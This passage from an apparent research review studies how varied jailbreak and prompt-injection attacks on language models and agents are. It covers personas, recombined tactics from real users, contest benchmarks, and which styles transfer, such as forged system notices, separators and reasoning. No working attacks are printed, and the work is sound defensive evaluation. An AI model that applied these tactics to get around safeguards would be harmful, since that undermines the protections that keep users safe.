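The claim is plausible, since a model that can rehearse attacks against a simulator may well find some that a short campaign misses. But it comes from a company describing its own security work, and outsiders can't check it. Listing the kinds of strategies and the number of human and automated attempts would make the evidence much stronger without revealing working attacks.

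### Giving writers suggestions

People and models working together could combine human judgement with a model's speed, but many professionals don't yet trust automated tools. In *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red teamers said they had high hopes for these tools but ended up not relying on them.

The best experiment on such help studied question writing. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to 20 versions of a writing task and collected 2,000 checked questions from each. In most versions, writers could request a suggested question about a Wikipedia passage, then accept, edit or ignore it. Some also received a suggested answer. All writers earned the same base rate, and those asked to fool a model earned a bonus each time they succeeded.

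The table compares unassisted writers with two groups who received suggestions, all trying to fool the same model. The suggestions came from a model trained on the human-written questions from *Beat the AI*, and the software first offered the ones that the target model got most wrong. The last two rows show how well a new model answered questions after training on each group's questions, scored by word overlap with the right answer.

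| | No help | Suggested questions | Suggested questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per question | 61.5 seconds | 63.9 seconds | 44.2 seconds |
| Questions that fooled the model | 1.9% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Time per success | 81 minutes | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Score on questions written against RoBERTa | 26.9 | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Average score on outside datasets | 58.8 | 56.7 | 55.2 |

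Suggested questions alone didn't reliably save time. In the nine versions that offered only questions, the typical time ranged from 54 to 72 seconds. In all six versions that added suggested answers, writers were faster than the unassisted group. Every assisted group trying to fool the model succeeded more often than the unassisted group.

The effect on later training was mixed. The best assisted sets raised scores by 6.1 points on questions written against BERT and 3.8 on those written against RoBERTa. But on the outside datasets, all 15 assisted sets gave lower scores than the unassisted set, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. They also did worse on questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model. The researchers describe these results as comparable, but a drop in all 15 sets needs explaining. The suggestions may have narrowed what people wrote, or the single unassisted set used in every comparison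 may have been unusually good.

Bartolo and colleagues treat the share of questions that fooled the model as an indicator of diversity, but writers could have raised that share by accepting many versions of the same trick. The study didn't measure how similar the questions were or sort them by method, so it shows that suggestions made people more productive but not that they led people to try a wider range of tricks.

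### Writing as somebody else

Another way to vary attacks is to use personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. A model rewrites a harmful request as the invented person might put it. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, added personas to RainbowPlus, the program that searches a grid of harms and styles. They used fixed experts, fixed ordinary users, and personas that a model generated to suit each request. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, extended the test from one target model to six.

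The success rates below count each prompt sent as one attempt. The diversity score is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, one model | Diversity | Success, six models | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
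| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Fixed experts made attacks more successful but less varied, probably because every prompt drew on the same person's vocabulary. Generated experts raised success by about half across the six models and slightly increased diversity. Generated ordinary users produced the most varied prompts but hardly improved success.

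Nurse, pilot and baker personas would raise this diversity score by using different words, even if all three presented a forbidden request as part of a story. The words most typical of successful prompts from generated personas of ordinary users include "story", "narrative" and "compelling", so many of these prompts may have used that approach. Both papers warn that the personas can be stereotypes, and the earlier one says that they aren't meant to reproduce what real people would try, so they are not a substitute for asking real people.

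The 2026 paper also includes a study of 11 industry practitioners using the method. They spent about ten minutes changing prompts by hand, ten with a list of harms and styles, and thirty writing personas and editing the results. All of them were surprised by prompts based on their own personas and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several used the model's suggestions to break out of repetitive patterns, often without following the suggestions themselves. One participant saw a suggestion about technical skill and instead wrote about a researcher under time pressure, which worked.

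Some participants were also more willing to push towards harmful content when describing an invented character than when writing as themselves, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. Discomfort, as well as habit and prizes, may therefore lead people to avoid some attacks, and using personas could reduce that discomfort with little effort.

The study can't show how much the personas helped. Everyone did the three parts in the same order, so later success may reflect practice, and the last part was also three times as long. People who edited more prompts had more successes (correlation 0.79), but each edit was another chance to succeed. Deng and colleagues didn't count the styles each person used with and without help, which would have directly tested whether the suggestions broadened their attacks.

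### Recombining what real users wrote

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studied chatbot users who had not been instructed to attack anything. Its researchers searched two public collections of conversations and found 16,854 prompts that appeared designed to get around a model's safety rules. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then identified these and other tactics across all the prompts, producing 105,438 descriptions, which software grouped into 5,688 clusters.

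That number is far larger than the 27 styles in the indirect injection contest, mainly because the clusters are much finer. Software merged descriptions only if they were very similar, and some clusters concern the topic or tone of a request. The total also can't be compared directly with the figures for machine-written attacks, since three automated methods each produced only 118 to 162 clusters, but from about 400 prompts.

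A smaller collection in the same analysis allows a better comparison. Its 666 prompts, which people had written and shared to get around safety rules, fell into 510 clusters. The three automated methods together supplied 1,196 prompts, which fell into at most 429 clusters, the total if no two methods shared any. By this count, people's prompts were more varied than those from the automated methods. Those methods date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer models might produce more varied prompts.

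The two collections of conversations also show how much human attackers differ from each other. One produced 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, but together they produced 5,688, so only about 741 seem to have been in both (29% of the smaller set and 19% of the larger). With such fine clusters, two groups of people can look very different, so a similar gap between people and a model wouldn't show that the model differs from people more than groups of people differ from each other.

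The researchers then gave a model a forbidden request and a random selection of the human tactics, and asked it to rewrite the request using those tactics. They compared the results with PAIR, an automated method in which a model repeatedly revises its attack in response to the target's answers. The second row below averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks on the same request within 30 tries.

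| | GPT-4: human tactics | GPT-4: PAIR | Vicuna: human tactics | Vicuna: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one success | 80% | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Average for one to five different attacks | 60% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| Tactics among all successes | 39 | 29 | 55 | 27 |
| Average similarity of all successes | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Both methods were about equally good at finding one successful attack, but the human tactics made it much easier to find several. The average similarity among successful attacks hardly differed, although the number of tactics doubled on Vicuna. The number of tactics isn't a reliable measure of variety either. AutoDAN, which starts from human-written prompts, used 36 tactics against Vicuna, but its successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.97, so they were nearly identical texts that each contained many tactics.

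### Do models find anything new?

Every tactic supplied to that model came from people, so the method could only find new combinations, but these can still matter a great deal. The 27 styles from the indirect injection contest can form 351 pairs and 17,550 sets of four. A filter might catch forged system notices in English and ordinary instructions in Welsh but miss a forged notice in Welsh. A developer who had tested each style separately would not know about that gap. A program can test thousands of combinations that people would never get round to.

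Most automated methods are built for this kind of work. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), they may keep prompts, archives of attacks, strategies or entire attack programs from one attack to the next, but they record what worked without the conditions that made it work. The paper's own method keeps explanations that later tests can disprove. An attacker with a correct explanation of a weakness could design an attack unlike any earlier one, so this approach is more likely than further rewriting to produce a new style.

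There is good evidence so far that models widen coverage by trying more versions, more combinations and more of the styles that people neglect, but little public evidence that they invent styles. Nasr and colleagues found no completely new strategy in their search, although they made no systematic count. OpenAI's report is the main evidence that models do invent styles. Labellers who use a list based on human attacks could also miss new styles.

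A direct test would need two groups of people and one model, all attacking the same agent with equivalent instructions, the same information and the same number of attempts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions used in human and automated exercises. One of its examples tells a model to act as a skilled red teamer and supplies principles and sample attacks. Those samples could prime the model to write similar attacks.

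Labellers would then sort every attempt, including failures, by style without knowing who or what had written it, and could add new styles to the list. The second group of people would show how many new styles an organiser would get by recruiting more attackers. If the first group finds ten styles, and the second group and the model each add two, the model is worth having only if it costs less than the second group or adds different styles from that group.

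## Whether benchmarks and defences built on contest attacks hold up

After a contest ends, companies reuse its successful attacks to score new models and train defences, so any clustering in the attacks can carry over to both. A model may score well because the test contains few of the styles that work on it, and a defence may block only the methods that contestants preferred.

### How organisers choose attacks for a benchmark

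The organisers of the 2025 agent contest used its attacks to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. They first used a stricter automatic judge to remove doubtful successes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, they then took up to five attacks for each pair of scenario and model, 4,700 in all. This was close to the maximum of 4,840 (44 scenarios × 22 models × 5 attacks) because participants had broken every model in every scenario.

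For the 2026 benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks per pair, 2,679 in total. Many pairs had fewer than nine, and some had none. The benchmark includes 344 attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model in the contest, and 44 that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. Participants broke Gemini about 1,670 times and Opus about 60 times, so the cap reduced the ratio from 28 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

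Such a cap does much less to balance authors and styles. Suppose a pair has 100 successful attacks. One participant wrote 60 of them from a single template, and only two of the 100 use a rare style. A random draw of nine will probably include five or six from that participant and has an 83% chance of missing the rare style. That style may still enter the benchmark through other pairs, but it will remain rare. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates within each pair, so a copy with one changed character counted as a new attack.

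The contest's style counts suggest that the benchmark may contain very few attacks of some styles. Appeals to emotion accounted for about 18 of the 8,648 successful attacks. If the benchmark kept the same proportions, it contains about six. A model that fails on one such appeal in ten would pass all six more than half the time, so the benchmark would probably miss this weakness.

### Which attacks work on other models

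Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 attacks on all 13 contest models and two others to measure transfer. They tried each attack once per model, leaving out scenarios that needed image support for models without it. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Model originally broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
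| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks in the benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time. That rate would have been zero if the benchmark had included only the attacks on Qwen3 VL, and above 10% if it had included only those on Sonnet 4.5. Just 23% of the benchmark's attacks came from those on the five Claude and GPT models, so it makes strong models look safer than a test built from attacks on other strong models would.

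Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, but the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, and those were probably among the easiest. The Qwen3 VL attacks must cover at least 31 scenarios, because each scenario could supply at most nine attacks. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which people broke both models.

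The 2025 contest provides better evidence on this point because participants broke every model in every scenario. Attacks that beat the more resistant models again tended to work on weaker ones, and attacks from many sources worked on the weaker models. Easy scenarios can't readily explain that pattern, so the attacks that beat resistant models were probably stronger. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a benchmark that draws on several models from one company may contain fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

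Results from single trials are noisy. Some attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model they had broken, though on the Claude and GPT models the attacks still worked at least half the time. Zero successes for Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

Exact tool commands, forged separators and forged conversation turns transferred best, each succeeding about 30% of the time. Forged reasoning, the most successful style in the contest itself, transferred 27% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because reasoning formats differ between models. These figures come mostly from attacks on weaker models, so they are a poor guide to which styles would work on a strong one.

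### How newer models score

When the 2025 benchmark appeared, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario. With ten attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios, including models that had not been in the contest.

Claude Opus 4.5 later did much better on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The observed 63% suggests that the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and highly resistant in others.

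By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the 2025 benchmark because its Claude models were at or near the maximum score. It switched to a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Selecting attacks this way should leave fewer that work only on weak targets. But it also removes attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model, and it may favour general templates over unusual styles.

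Anthropic's July results show how much a model's rank depends on who wrote the attacks and what kind of agent they targeted. The first column below gives the chance that at least one of 15 contest attacks works. The others give the share of individual attempts that worked, first for a model trained to write attacks, targeting coding agents, and then for professional red teamers, targeting browser agents. The tested models had extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

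| Model | Contest attacks | Trained attacker, coding | Professionals, browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 had the worst score of the four models on the contest attacks and the best on both other tests. Mythos 5 did well on the contest attacks, and in June Anthropic described its result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best so far. Yet professionals' browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded nearly 30% of the time. The contest benchmark has no browser scenarios, so this gap may come from the setting as well as the attacks. Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped all the browser attacks on Mythos 5.

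The contest benchmark clearly separates some models. At least one of 15 attacks worked 16.5% of the time on Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 20% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include their own safeguards.

In September, Anthropic reported results on an enlarged version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Part of the rise may have come from a testing change that sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier blocked them. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test.

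Anthropic now leaves out models that contestants attacked directly, because attacks tailored to those models make them look worse than their rivals. This makes the ranking fairer, but the remaining models are tested only on attacks written for other models. Their scores measure whether old attacks still work, which can differ greatly from what new attackers could achieve. In the transfer test, for example, attacks written for other models succeeded against Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time, but people who attacked it directly had broken it in about a third of the scenarios.

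### When the attacker improves

Gray Swan's trained attacker, Shade, shows how quickly a reassuring result can change. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic also reported results for a stronger version trained for longer and on more diverse attacks.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection detectors |
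|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same scenarios, so the earlier figure mostly reflected the attacker's limits. More varied training may have caused part of the rise, but so could longer training. A useful follow-up would train two attackers for the same length of time, one on a narrow set of attacks and one on a varied set.

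The test favours the attacker, which practised on the same 40 scenarios. The results also describe whole products better than individual models. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came from requests that a classifier had passed to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5 did beat the models themselves.

### Defences trained on known attacks

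Developers can train a model on known attacks so that it learns to resist them. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this kind. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.

MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test set, but Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 96% of the time. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. Human participants in the 2026 contest also broke Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist such attacks. Their successes against it supplied 217 attacks for the benchmark, more than those against GPT-5 or Grok 4.

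Separate filters that flag suspicious text did little better. Nasr and colleagues attacked four, at least three of which were trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. It used the filter's confidence after each attempt, which real attackers often cannot see.

The similarity of their training attacks does not fully explain why these defences failed. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching use no training attacks, because they only change how the software presents text to the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search still beat both. Most of the attacks on the trained defences posed as system messages, one of the most familiar styles, so the attacker needed only new versions of a common style, not a neglected one.

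More variety can still help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training a target against narrow attacks nearly eliminated one group of attacks but left many older human-written ones working. A developer therefore needs many styles of attack, and many attempts to get around the defence within each style. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only when it kept searching for attacks on the current model. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

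### Contest attackers and real attackers

A benchmark that covers every contest style evenly could still misrepresent real attacks. Contestants in 2026 saw the conversation and knew their target action, while a criminal usually has to guess what tools an agent has and what the user has asked. About 8% of contest attempts contained an exact tool command. Such commands are much harder to write without that information, so they are probably rarer outside contests.

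Real attackers can also interact with an agent more than once and send the same attack to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If it worked on 0.5% of the agents that read it, about five people would be affected, so an attack can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. Sending attacks in bulk would favour general templates, much as the prizes did.

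Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Devin, an AI coding agent. For example, he extracted personal information from Copilot and planted spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The demonstrations show that prompt injection works on deployed products, but a researcher looking for flaws may choose different methods from a thief. To compare the styles of contest and real-world attacks directly, someone would need to collect injections from live websites and real emails, including failed attempts, and label them using the same list of styles as the contest attacks.

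### Changing how contests work

Organisers could pay for new styles, which none of the agent contests described here has done directly. The closest attempts were LLMail-Inject's bonus for challenges that few teams solved and Gray Swan's small prizes for interesting attacks. Evidence from models suggests that such a reward can work. Beutel and colleagues used one to get more varied attacks, with only a moderate loss of success. In a human contest, participants might add a sentence in a rare style to a familiar attack to collect the bonus. To check for this, the organiser could delete that sentence, rerun the attack several times, and withhold the bonus if the attack worked equally often.

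Weak limits on similar entries already exist, such as the removal of exact duplicates in 2026 and the blocking of close paraphrases in LLMail-Inject's second phase. Benchmark builders could also accept only one attack per template from each participant for each pair of scenario and model. In the earlier example, the participant with 60 versions of a template would then supply one attack instead of five or six. But few attacks succeed against resistant models. Only about 60 succeeded against Opus 4.5, so strict limits could leave too few for a useful test.

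Updating the target is the change organisers have tried most. Gray Swan runs regular contests with new models and scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues aim to update their benchmark every quarter. They also hope to use more realistic scenarios, test attacks more than once and spread participants' attention more evenly across models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the 2026 contest, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. The question-writing experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives some reason to expect that updating the target will produce more varied attacks. But if the same few dozen people dominate every round, new targets alone may not bring in methods those people don't know.

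Another option is to keep some participants' work for testing only. Adversarial NLI did this with some of its writers, but the contests have only limited who can see the attacks. The organisers planned a private leaderboard for the 2025 benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most attack texts from the public, but gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. For Anthropic, these make up about 48% of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark. If a company trained on them, a good score might show only that its model had learned these attacks and their writers' habits.

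An organiser could prevent this by pairing participants with similar levels of activity, then randomly assigning one of each pair to a training group and the other to a test group. Companies would receive only the training group's attacks. Suppose a model trained on these attacks then resists 99% of new attacks by the training group but only 95% of attacks by the test group. The difference would suggest that the model had partly learned the habits of individual attackers, as in the experiments with held-out question writers.

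Results by style would expose weaknesses that a single score hides. If the 2026 benchmark kept the contest's proportions, about 25 of its 2,679 attacks use repeated instructions. If half of those succeeded against a model and all other attacks failed, the overall attack success rate would be about 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues published success rates by style for the contest, but Anthropic divides its benchmark results by type of agent. According to a June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, other developers published less. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no prompt injection result for its Gemini 3 models.

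Estimating unseen styles has so far only been proposed for these contests. If an organiser treated each of 464 participants as one sample, and 12 styles each came from only one person, the Good-Turing method would predict about 12/464 new styles per additional participant, or roughly one for every 39 newcomers. This assumes that newcomers resemble earlier participants.
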